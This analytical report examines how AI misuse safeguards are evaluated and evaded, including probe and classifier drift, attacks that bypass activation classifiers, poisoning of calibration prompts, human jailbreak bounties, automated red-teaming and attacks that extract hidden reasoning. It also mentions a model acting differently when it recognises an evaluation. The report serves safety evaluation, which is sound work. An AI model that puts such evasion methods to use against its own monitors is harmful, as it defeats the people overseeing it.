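A rise in false positives mainly harms legitimate users. Recall also rises, as in the Mistral-7B example, where it went from 40% to 79%. The one large change in the other direction was more dangerous, because recall fell from 74% to 37% between two instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B and the classifier then missed most attacks. AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer who checked only AUROC would not have noticed the problem.

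Training meant to make a model safer can disturb a classifier's threshold more than general training does. Shire and Kim trained the base Mistral-7B briefly on a safety dataset, and in the worst layer the false positive rate reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target.

The developer can fix this by running the updated model over about 1,000 stored harmless prompts and resetting the threshold from their new scores, which requires no new labels or retraining. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it, this brought the false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall can still end up below its old level, as in the Mistral-7B example with the large rise, where it was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair.

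The same stored prompts can show whether a repair is needed. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, a check based on the average and spread of the prompts' scores detected 92% of the damaging changes and cleared 90% of the rest, while a check based on AUROC detected 2% of the damaging changes.

Developers have to protect the stored prompts from tampering. When Shire and Kim let an attacker replace 1% of them with selected harmful ones, the reset threshold let through more than 98% of harmful prompts. Live traffic is a risky substitute because the share of attacks in it can change. When that share rose from 1% to 5% between the old and new samples, recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

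A company that trains its own model and classifier can run these checks before each release. The risk is greater for a business that builds a classifier on someone else's model and does not control when updates arrive.

### Attackers with and without access to the model's internals

An attacker who has a copy of both the model and the classifier can calculate how a change in wording affects the classifier's score, and can practise without anyone noticing. An attacker using a closed service sees only the answers, and perhaps a notice that the system has blocked one. They have to learn by trial and error, and each failed attempt may draw attention to their account. Researchers with each kind of access have evaded activation classifiers.

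*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave the attacker full access to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and to a classifier that used activations from one of the model's layers. The classifier was meant to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model processes. The attack cut the classifier's recall from 100% to 47.5% at a 5% false positive rate, and the model still followed the hidden instructions. An attack with full access also defeated the activation classifier that Sadhu and colleagues built. In the Gemini tests, by contrast, the model that rewrote the prompts had no access to Gemini's activations.

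An attacker who can tamper with a model update has more power than either. Shire and Kim simulated such tampering for three categories of harm. In one category, it reduced detection in three out of five attempts, and neither the AUROC check nor the check on stored harmless prompts revealed the tampering. A further check with labelled harmful prompts did, but they designed it after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to get around it.

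### Do activation and text classifiers miss the same attacks?

The usual argument for combining an activation classifier with a text classifier is that an attack must defeat both at once. Wording that lowers one classifier's score may not change the other's. The wording must also keep the request clear enough for the model to give useful help.

This works only if either classifier can block an answer on its own. In a cascade such as Anthropic's, an attack that gets past the linear probe never reaches the text classifier. Running both classifiers on every exchange would fix this but lose most of the compute savings.

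The benefit also depends on how often the classifiers miss the same attacks. In the Gemini tests, the rolling-means probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. If their errors were independent, 8.8% of the attacks would get past both. If the probe missed every attack that Flash missed, 20.7% would get past both, and adding the probe would catch no additional attacks. Kramár and colleagues do not report how often both missed the same prompt. Their cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, which suggests some independence, but the uncertainty was large.

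Letting either classifier block an answer also increases false positives. On the harmless security conversations, the probe flagged 11.5% and Flash 19.7%, so together they would flag between 19.7% and 31.1%. For a fair test of a combination, the thresholds therefore have to be raised until the combined false positive rate matches a single classifier's.

The best direct evidence that activation and text classifiers make independent errors comes from the attack on Qwen3-4B in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* The attack cut the activation classifier's recall by about half, while a separate text classifier's recall on the same prompts fell only from 62.5% to 60.0%. After the attack, the activation classifier missed 52.5% of cases and the text classifier missed 40%. If their errors were independent, 21% of cases would get past both. But the attacker targeted only the activation classifier,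 so the combination still needs to be tested against someone who targets both.

In non-adaptive tests, text guards and activation classifiers have somewhat different strengths. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a text guard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests with a false positive rate of 3.0%, while an activation classifier caught 64.7% with a false positive rate of 3.7%. On jailbreaks, the activation classifier's detection rate was 30.6 percentage points higher than the text guard's.

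*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found a smaller difference. On requests reworded to look like the opposite class, linear probes and classifiers built on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) caught almost the same share of harmful prompts at matched false alarm rates. The probes did clearly better only on prompts that placed the request inside a misleading frame, where their AUROC was 0.11 higher, and they needed 2,000 labelled examples of each class to do so. Classifiers with similar scores can still make different mistakes, but the scores give little reason to expect that combining the two will help much.

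The two audits found errors that activation and text classifiers share. Schwarz trained simple text classifiers, which used only words or short runs of characters, on the same 200 examples. These classifiers flagged 66% to 80% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. The text guards that Sadhu and colleagues tested were as insensitive to the rule as the activation classifier. Text and activation classifiers trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. Anthropic trained its linear probes on labels from a language-model classifier, so the probes may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

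These results support combining the two kinds of classifier against attacks designed to defeat one of them, but much less so for dual-use requests, where both classifiers may be reacting to the same topic.

### From open models to closed production systems

The error rates measured on open models are not reliable estimates of the error rate of a closed production system. Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, activations from one layer and small training sets. Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system, and Schwarz notes that the matched pairs are not a sample of real traffic. A production classifier may do better because its developer has more varied training data, reads more layers and resets the threshold at every release. It may do worse because real users write in more languages and settings than these tests cover.

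Full-access attacks on open models show what someone with the weights can do, but not how many attempts an ordinary customer would need. It is also unclear whether an evasion developed on an open model would work on a closed one. In an earlier experiment, linear probes moved directly between two open models did no better than chance, which suggests that the relevant directions differ between models. An attack that changes the meaning of a request, rather than exploiting one model's activations, might transfer more easily.

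The Gemini tests are closer to production because they used a commercial model, but they covered only prompts about cyberattacks.

In any system with a fixed threshold, the false positive rate can change even when AUROC is stable, however large the model is, so a developer has to measure the rate again after each update. A company also has to test its own system to learn whether its activation and text classifiers fail on the same inputs. OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 do not show this, because they compare checks on prompts with checks on answers, not activation classifiers with text classifiers.

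## Red-teaming by people and what hours without a success show

Developers also pay people to attack their safeguards, because their own tests can miss some of the ways a safeguard fails. Anthropic has published results from six such campaigns since the start of 2025. It ran them with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. The public result is usually a number of hours and a number of successes, such as over 1,700 hours and no universal jailbreak. How much readers can infer about a safeguard from these numbers depends on how the developer set up the campaign.

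### The choices that define a campaign

The organiser makes at least six choices that affect the result:

- Who the testers are. An hour from a newcomer adds as much to the total as an hour from an expert with automated tools.
- What earns a reward. Testers have little reason to improve an attack that has already earned the maximum.
- Which questions testers must get answered. In Anthropic's first campaign, over 30 reports contained an adequate answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest.
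- How the organiser grades answers, and how much of the grading testers see.
- How long testers have, and what ends the campaign.
- Whether testers attack the system that customers use. A test version that blocks more is harder to break, but its result may not apply to the version on sale.

### The 2025 prototype

The first campaign tested a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic used Claude 3 Opus to score most applicants for effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and had at least three blocked.

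Over two months, the testers looked for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the method worked on.

Anthropic graded the answers with rubrics, which list the points a detailed answer should cover. It wrote each rubric from the answers of a model without safeguards, and another model counted how many points a tester's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the model without safeguards. Testers learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. A real attacker without technical training would not have this help in telling good answers from bad ones.

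The testers submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic analysed 85 after removing those that were invalid, off-topic or superseded. None of those 85 had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model's answer, no report had more than five passing answers, and no tester had more than six across all their reports.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, and they did not count it as a classifier failure. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could still have used the error. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later warned that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks.

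The nine best reports probably overstate how much help the testers got. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading, by asking vaguer questions or getting answers that scored points because they were very long. The researchers read high-scoring answers and found that many lacked the context someone would need to act on them.

The larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for release. A system that refuses so much is hard to attack successfully, so the prototype's record is weak evidence about a safeguard that people could use. An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the recorded attacks, but the testers had not tried to defeat that version.

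The headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the cautious end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers divided the usage logs into short periods and counted a period as work if the tester sent at least one prompt in it. They chose the length of the periods so that the resulting hours matched those that 69 testers reported in a survey. The estimate could be too high if testers overstated their hours.

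### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of its classifiers, which had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers, updated after the event, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All 339 passed the first level, so the count apparently leaves out people who didn't.

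Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak. It considered another method borderline because the entrant had to adapt it for some questions and supply parts of the final answer. The other two entrants each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

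The demonstration began without prizes. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The successes came a few days later, but it is impossible to tell whether the money, the practice or both led to them.

The automatic grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader. It regraded the work of two people who had stopped at the last level.

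According to Anthropic, the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants could check each answer with the grader, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weakness they found.

### Four campaigns on later classifiers

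Anthropic continued with invite-only bounties. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the company moved participants from one of these bounties to a new programme testing the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4. Some testers could therefore bring experience from one campaign to the next.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports campaigns against four successive designs, from the separate input and output classifiers to the linear probe with a combined score. Testers again had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand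 prompts.

| System tested | Prompts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Discovery rate per thousand prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Linear probe, then combined score | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The last system underwent an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The tester who found its one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours.

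The last row has the lowest rate, but that rate is imprecise because it is based on one discovery. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand prompts, which includes every rate in the table. The evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is somewhat better. The three systems that used them had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 prompts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in favour of exchange classifiers would occur about one time in 20.

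The campaigns differed in other ways besides their classifiers. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old ones with their rubrics, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It also raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for narrower ones. Testers therefore had less reason to report an attack that got answers to six questions, even though the discovery rate includes such attacks.

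Prompts are an imperfect measure of effort too. In the last campaign, testers averaged about 114 prompts per hour, or one every 32 seconds. If they had doubled the number of prompts by adding small variations and found nothing more, the number of discoveries per prompt would have halved without any change in the safeguard.

Anthropic also compares systems by the shortest time anyone needed to find a high-risk vulnerability, and the last system's 30 hours was the longest of the four. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries. The five discoveries in the previous system took 33 hours on average. If the times followed an exponential distribution with that average, the quickest of five discoveries would average about 7 hours, while a single discovery would average 33. The last system could therefore have the longest minimum time only because testers found just one vulnerability in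 it.

### How the success rule changes the result

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in its abstract that no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. Its detailed results support a stronger claim, that no attack answered all eight with even half that level of detail. For example, if an unguarded model averaged ten rubric points on every question, an attack would need at least five points on each of the eight to pass.

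A finding of no successes is stronger when the rule for success is looser. Under the slightly looser rule of more than five questions, the same 1,736 hours produced one success instead of none. Red-teamers had four successes against the separate classifiers under the stricter rule and 13 under the looser one. Against the exchange classifier, they had one under the stricter rule and two under the looser one. In the public demonstration, one entrant succeeded if only a clearly universal jailbreak counts, two if the borderline one also counts, and four if passing all the levels is enough.

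Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose a universal jailbreak as the goal because, like OpenAI, they were mainly concerned about novices who need help with many steps. They add that these novices could not check the answers themselves.

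This reasoning doesn't cover attackers who combine jailbreaks. Two of the successful entrants in the demonstration used several jailbreaks to get detailed answers to all eight questions. A real attacker who did this would have the same information as someone with a universal jailbreak.

The distinction between finding a way past safeguards and finding a universal jailbreak has also mattered after a release. Within three days of the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) nonetheless stated on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding minor because less capable models could produce the same results.

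### A bound from zero successes

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours doesn't mean that the rate of discovery is zero, but it does make high rates unlikely. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour and that every hour has the same independent chance of success. The probability of finding none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−rT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

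r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

With T = 1,736, the bound is 3/1,736, or about 0.0017 universal jailbreaks per hour (one per 580 hours). If the true rate were higher, the campaign would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none.

The result doesn't rule out that fifteen people working 40 hours a week, or 600 hours in total, would find about one universal jailbreak a week. The true rate may be much lower. If it were one per 2,500 hours, the campaign would have had about a 50% chance of finding none.

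The looser rule counts the one high-risk vulnerability found in 1,736 hours as a success, which weakens the 95% upper bound to about one success per 370 hours.

A campaign of this size could easily have found no universal jailbreak in a system known to have one. Entrants in the public demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a campaign of 1,736 hours has a 63% chance of finding none. Testers found four in the separate classifiers over 695,000 prompts, and at that rate, a campaign of 198,000 prompts has a 32% chance of finding none. These comparisons are rough because the tests differed, but they suggest that the last campaign was too short to establish on its own that the new system resists universal jailbreaks better.

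### Why the hours are neither independent nor equal

The formula assumes that every hour of testing has the same chance of success, regardless of the hours before it. But testers build on what they learned earlier, so a person's fiftieth hour is probably more productive than their first. One universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop. If every attack took that long, 17 people working 100 hours each could each finish one, but 174 people working ten hours each could not finish any, even though both groups would report about 1,700 hours.

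Most testers in the earlier campaigns probably worked for much less than 100 hours. Active testers of the prototype averaged about 26 hours each, and participants in the demonstration about 11. The universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers took 27 hours on average.

The demonstration shows how learning can make the bound misleading. If entrants spread their time evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,640 hours by the end of the fifth day without anyone passing all the levels. The formula would then have given an upper bound on the success rate of one per 880 hours. Even at that rate, the remaining 1,060 hours would have produced only about 1.2 successes on average, but four entrants succeeded.

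Differences in skill have a similar effect. Suppose that only a tenth of the 1,736 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak. Only about 174 hours then count as evidence about those people, and the upper bound on their success rate is one success per 58 hours instead of one per 580.

In Anthropic's bounty campaign against the system with two language-model classifiers, participants submitted 569,000 prompts without finding a jailbreak that got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not establish that no such jailbreak existed.

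The number of hours is also uncertain. For the last system, Anthropic estimated it with the same kind of log analysis as for the prototype, using five-minute intervals. This method counts only five minutes for a tester who sends one prompt and then spends an hour planning the next, but it could add eight hours for a script that sends a prompt every five minutes overnight. For the prototype, the 90% interval for the hours puts the bound between one success per 1,080 hours and one per 2,470.

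### Rewards and stopping rules

The money offered affects who takes part and how long they continue. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the prototype campaign, or about $20 per estimated hour, including nearly $3,000 for answering surveys. The prizes in the demonstration came to about $15 per hour. These are averages, and most participants probably earned nothing.

Testers have less financial incentive to work on a safeguard that is harder to break. With a reward of $35,000 and one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, a tester can expect to earn about $60 per hour. At one per 2,500 hours, that falls to $14. Skilled testers with better-paid alternatives may then leave, and hobbyists may supply more of the later hours. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak might also keep it or sell it elsewhere if it is worth more than the reward.

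The payment rule can also affect how powerful the reported attacks are. Testers of the prototype were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives might have led to more powerful attacks. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail.

The bound also holds only if the decision to stop testing does not depend on the results. A fixed closing date, like the one Anthropic set for the demonstration, meets this condition. The figure becomes too optimistic if a developer ends a campaign early because it has gone well, or repairs the system after each successful attack and reports only the hours since the last repair.

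A developer that tests several versions and publishes only the best result could also make a weak system look strong. If testers spend 1,736 hours on each of four equally weak systems, and find universal jailbreaks in each at an average rate of one per 1,736 hours, each system has a 37% chance of finishing with no successes. The chance that at least one of the four does so is 84%. Anthropic published the results for all four of its systems, so readers can take the number of systems tested into account.

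### What a total of hours can and cannot establish

Many hours of red-teaming without a success are good evidence that there are no attacks the participants could easily find. If they could find a universal jailbreak every 100 hours on average, 1,736 hours should have produced about 17. Finding none would be very unlikely, even if the estimate of hours were off by a factor of two.

Hours of testing are much less useful for ruling out rare successes. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a success, more than 17 times the length of the last campaign. Hours from ordinary bounty hunters, however many, would not establish the same for a specialist team, whose success rate may be quite different. The result also applies only to the questions and the version that the testers attacked.

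The total hours without a success would be more informative alongside the number of testers, the hours worked by the most persistent ones, and their record of finding jailbreaks. Twenty people who had each broken an earlier version and then each failed for 80 hours would be better evidence than 160 newcomers who each gave up after ten hours.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the company's current bounty, a continuing programme in which testers attack a copy of its most advanced model protected by the same classifiers that customers face. This removes the gap between the tested and deployed systems that made the prototype's record hard to interpret. Because the programme is continuing, it can also detect weaknesses that appear after an update. Its questions cover only biological threats, however, so its results provide little evidence about other kinds of misuse.

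Outsiders also can do little to check the results. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them, without Anthropic's permission, from revealing the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic alone decides which reports deserve a reward. If it again announces a number of hours spent without finding a universal jailbreak, readers will have to trust its count of both the hours and the successes.

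## Automated red-teaming and what computing hours show

Developers also have programs attack their safeguards, because a program can make far more attempts than a team of people. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on such attacks for GPT-5.6 and reported that its best jailbreak had stopped working by the end. Computing hours are weak evidence of how many kinds of attack a search has covered.

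### How a program searches for jailbreaks

In automated red-teaming, an attacking program, usually a language model, proposes a prompt or a plan for a whole conversation. The target model answers with its safeguards running. A grader, often another language model, scores how much prohibited help the answer contains, and the attacking program uses the score to choose its next attempt.

Most attempts fail, so a program that learns only whether each attempt succeeded gets little guidance before its first success. Developers can give it more information. For much of its internal red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers cannot see.

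OpenAI says it used three families of search on GPT-5.6. In general terms, optimisation-based search changes an attack repeatedly and keeps the changes that raise the score. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model so that each success makes similar attacks more likely. Test-time search leaves the attacking model unchanged and uses the computing to produce, compare and revise many candidate attacks.

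Each family of methods can miss attacks. Optimisation may settle on an attack that no small change improves, even though a very different one would work better. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may keep repeating whatever first earned a reward. Test-time search is limited by the range of ideas the attacking model already produces. Revising a failed attack isn't always worthwhile either, since ten fresh attempts worked better than ten turns of revision in Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini.

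An automated search can also exploit mistakes in the grader. Human testers of Anthropic's 2025 prototype got passing grades for long or vague answers, and a program that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find similar weaknesses. It helps to check the resulting jailbreaks on tasks with a definite outcome, such as writing code that either works or doesn't.

### What 700,000 GPU hours bought

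OpenAI gives the total for GPT-5.6 in A100-equivalent GPU hours. GPUs are the chips that run most language models, and Nvidia introduced the A100 GPU in 2020. An hour on a chip five times as fast would count as five A100-equivalent hours. The total is about 80 years on one A100, or 29 days on 1,000 of them. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per hour, this much computing would cost about $1 million.

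The 700,000 hours measure the amount of computing used, and the number of attacks they covered depends on how long each one took. They would cover 42 million attempts if each took one minute of computing, or 70,000 if each was a ten-hour hacking task. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts or divide the hours among the three families. It also does not say whether the total includes the attacking programs and graders as well as GPT-5.6.

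Even the number of attempts would not show how many kinds of attack were tried, because a million attempts could all be rewordings of one idea. Suppose the attacking program has a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing a certain kind of jailbreak on each attempt. After 42 million independent attempts, the chance of having found it is about 4%. Doubling the number of attempts raises this to 8%. A better attacker with a one-in-10-million chance per attempt would have a 98% chance of finding it within the original 42 million.

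Totals from different campaigns are also hard to compare. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra took 200,000 A100-equivalent hours, counting only the computing used by Astra itself. If the attacking and helper models used twice as much computing as Astra, that portion would have taken 600,000 hours in total. OpenAI adds that newer attackers such as GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming agent, find more for the same computing. Astra's smaller figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tested it less thoroughly.

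### The best jailbreak on CyberGym

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from the GPT-5.6 campaign on CyberGym, a public benchmark in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software. A task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as running a command or reading a file, and the jailbreak has to get past the safeguards throughout. The share of tasks completed therefore shows both whether the jailbreak works on varied tasks and whether it makes the model less capable.

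| Setting | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, before further mitigations | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, after further mitigations | 0% |

Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, for instance by requiring it to answer in cipher. This one had almost no such effect. The measured difference was 0.6 percentage points, and chance alone would often produce a larger one, even with 1,000 tasks. Anyone who got this jailbreak past the safeguards would have had nearly all of the model's ability.

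If OpenAI measured the 83.6% on the ordinary model with blocking off, it also suggests that refusal training was not stopping these tasks. In that case, the fall from 83.0% to 10.0% was mostly due to the runtime safeguards, which stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbroken model could otherwise complete.

Long tasks, like long conversations, give the safeguard more chances to block an attack. If every task took 200 steps, an independent 1% chance of a block at each step would be enough to stop most of them. But the errors may not have been independent. The 10.0% average is also compatible with a jailbreak that worked nearly every time on one kind of task and never on the rest. That would be more dangerous, because an attacker interested in that kind of task could rely on it.

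### Why 0% describes only one attack

OpenAI used this jailbreak to decide how to strengthen its safeguards, then tested the new safeguards against the same jailbreak. Any fix that recognised the attack, even a filter for one distinctive phrase, would have reduced its success rate to 0%. OpenAI's mitigations may have been much broader than that, but the 0% result doesn't measure how broad they were.

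Suppose a search finds four jailbreaks that complete 10%, 9%, 7% and 4% of the tasks. A narrow fix stops only the first, so an attacker can still complete 9% of the tasks with the second. A broad fix might stop all four, along with others that nobody has found. Retesting the first jailbreak would give 0% after either fix. The statistical bound for a test with no successes would not distinguish them either, because here it would cover only further uses of that jailbreak.

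To test general robustness, OpenAI would have to run a new search against the strengthened system. That search would probably find jailbreaks, because OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6.

The mitigations could also have blocked more legitimate work. OpenAI gives no matching before-and-after figures for harmless security tasks, so the effect on them is unknown.

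### Old and new attacks on GPT-6 Astra

A regression test repeats an old test after a change to check that an earlier fix still works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes regression tests on earlier jailbreaks and new rounds of attacks with the company's latest automated attackers. The system card gives the results.

The old jailbreaks revealed no material regressions. The cybersecurity jailbreaks produced no qualifying result on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI also tried systematic variations of established attacks, which produced no successful exploits on the benchmark. Astra was capable of producing them, since OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access. However, an attack developed against an older model can fail on a new one because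 the two models respond differently, so some of these failures may have had little to do with the safeguards.

The searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI then added mitigations, which it continues to test. The safeguards had therefore held against known attacks and their variations, but not against some new ones. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because help with developing an exploit is a looser test of success than a completed exploit. OpenAI gives no success rates for the new jailbreaks.

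Access to Astra's chain of thought and the safeguard policies made these searches easier. An outsider with the same tools and budget but without this access might not have found the new jailbreaks. A failed search with this access is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards work than one without it.

OpenAI also tested the models without their runtime safeguards on a fixed set of prompts from automated attackers. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model refused and includes the two cheaper GPT-6 models.

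| Kind of prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol favours the newer models because the attackers designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier ones. OpenAI therefore describes the older models' low scores as expected. A fairer comparison would give the attackers the same budget to develop new prompts against each model. OpenAI also cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

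Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. That half better tests robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but the published rates combine both halves. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall. If all of those failures came from the unfamiliar half, it failed on 17% of the prompts in that half.

A new model can also be less robust than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports such a loss for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. According to passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model refuses more often when a conversation looks like a test, automated red-teaming with thousands of artificial prompts will underestimate how often a jailbreak would work in ordinary use.

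### A second result, on hidden reasoning

OpenAI withholds the full text of its models' chain of thought from users. One reason is to guard against distillation, or training one model on the output of another. A competitor that obtained the hidden reasoning could use it to build a model with similar abilities but without comparable safeguards. In OpenAI's internal study, models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than models trained on summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

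OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July 2026. Its operators manipulated their interactions with the models until the models reproduced the protected reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes the company's defences. In its automated tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

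IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes these tests as adaptive and black-box, so the attackers could adjust their methods but could not see inside the system. This makes the results stronger than the CyberGym result in one respect, because OpenAI was not just repeating an attack it had already fixed. Whether the low rates would hold against other attackers depends partly on whether the test attackers had also supplied training examples for the model or its classifiers.

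The rates combine results from six attacking models, so one model may have succeeded more often than the combined rates suggest. If each model made the same number of attempts and five of them never succeeded, the sixth would have succeeded 1.2% of the time on earlier requests and 5.4% on current ones. A real attacker would choose the best method, so the highest of the six rates matters more than the average.

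The comparison also involves several changes at once. OpenAI replaced the model, trained the new one to refuse extraction requests, added classifiers for prompts and answers, and restricted the reuse of reasoning through its API. Testing each model with each set of safeguards would show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards.

The API restrictions may explain why the rate fell 270-fold for earlier requests but only about 25-fold for current ones. If someone alters an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. This doesn't require recognising the attack, so new wording alone should not defeat it. Protection for the current request's reasoning probably depends more on refusals and classifiers, which have to recognise the attack.

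How much protection 0.2% gives depends on how many successes an attacker needs. If 0.2% is the chance of success on each request, one million requests would yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning, compared with 540,000 before, which is a large loss for someone collecting training data. But someone who needed only one success would have an 86% chance of getting it within 1,000 independent attempts. The same 0.2% would be much less reassuring for a jailbreak that helps with a weapon, because one success may be enough.

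### A stronger design

A better test of general robustness would divide the attackers into two groups. The developer would use one group to find and fix weaknesses, and hold the other back until the fixes were finished. The held-out attackers should use different methods, because a second copy of the same program would probably find mostly the same attacks.

The developer would then give the held-out attackers the same budget against the old and new versions of the safeguard, starting a new search each time. The budget should include the computing used by the attackers, the guarded model and the graders. OpenAI's 200,000-hour figure for Astra covers only one of these, so it could leave out much of the computing used.

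The result would be a curve of the best attack's success rate against the computing used to find it. These invented figures show why a single point on the curve is not enough.

| Search budget, in A100-equivalent hours | Before any fix | After a fix for one attack | After a broad improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 69% | 10% |

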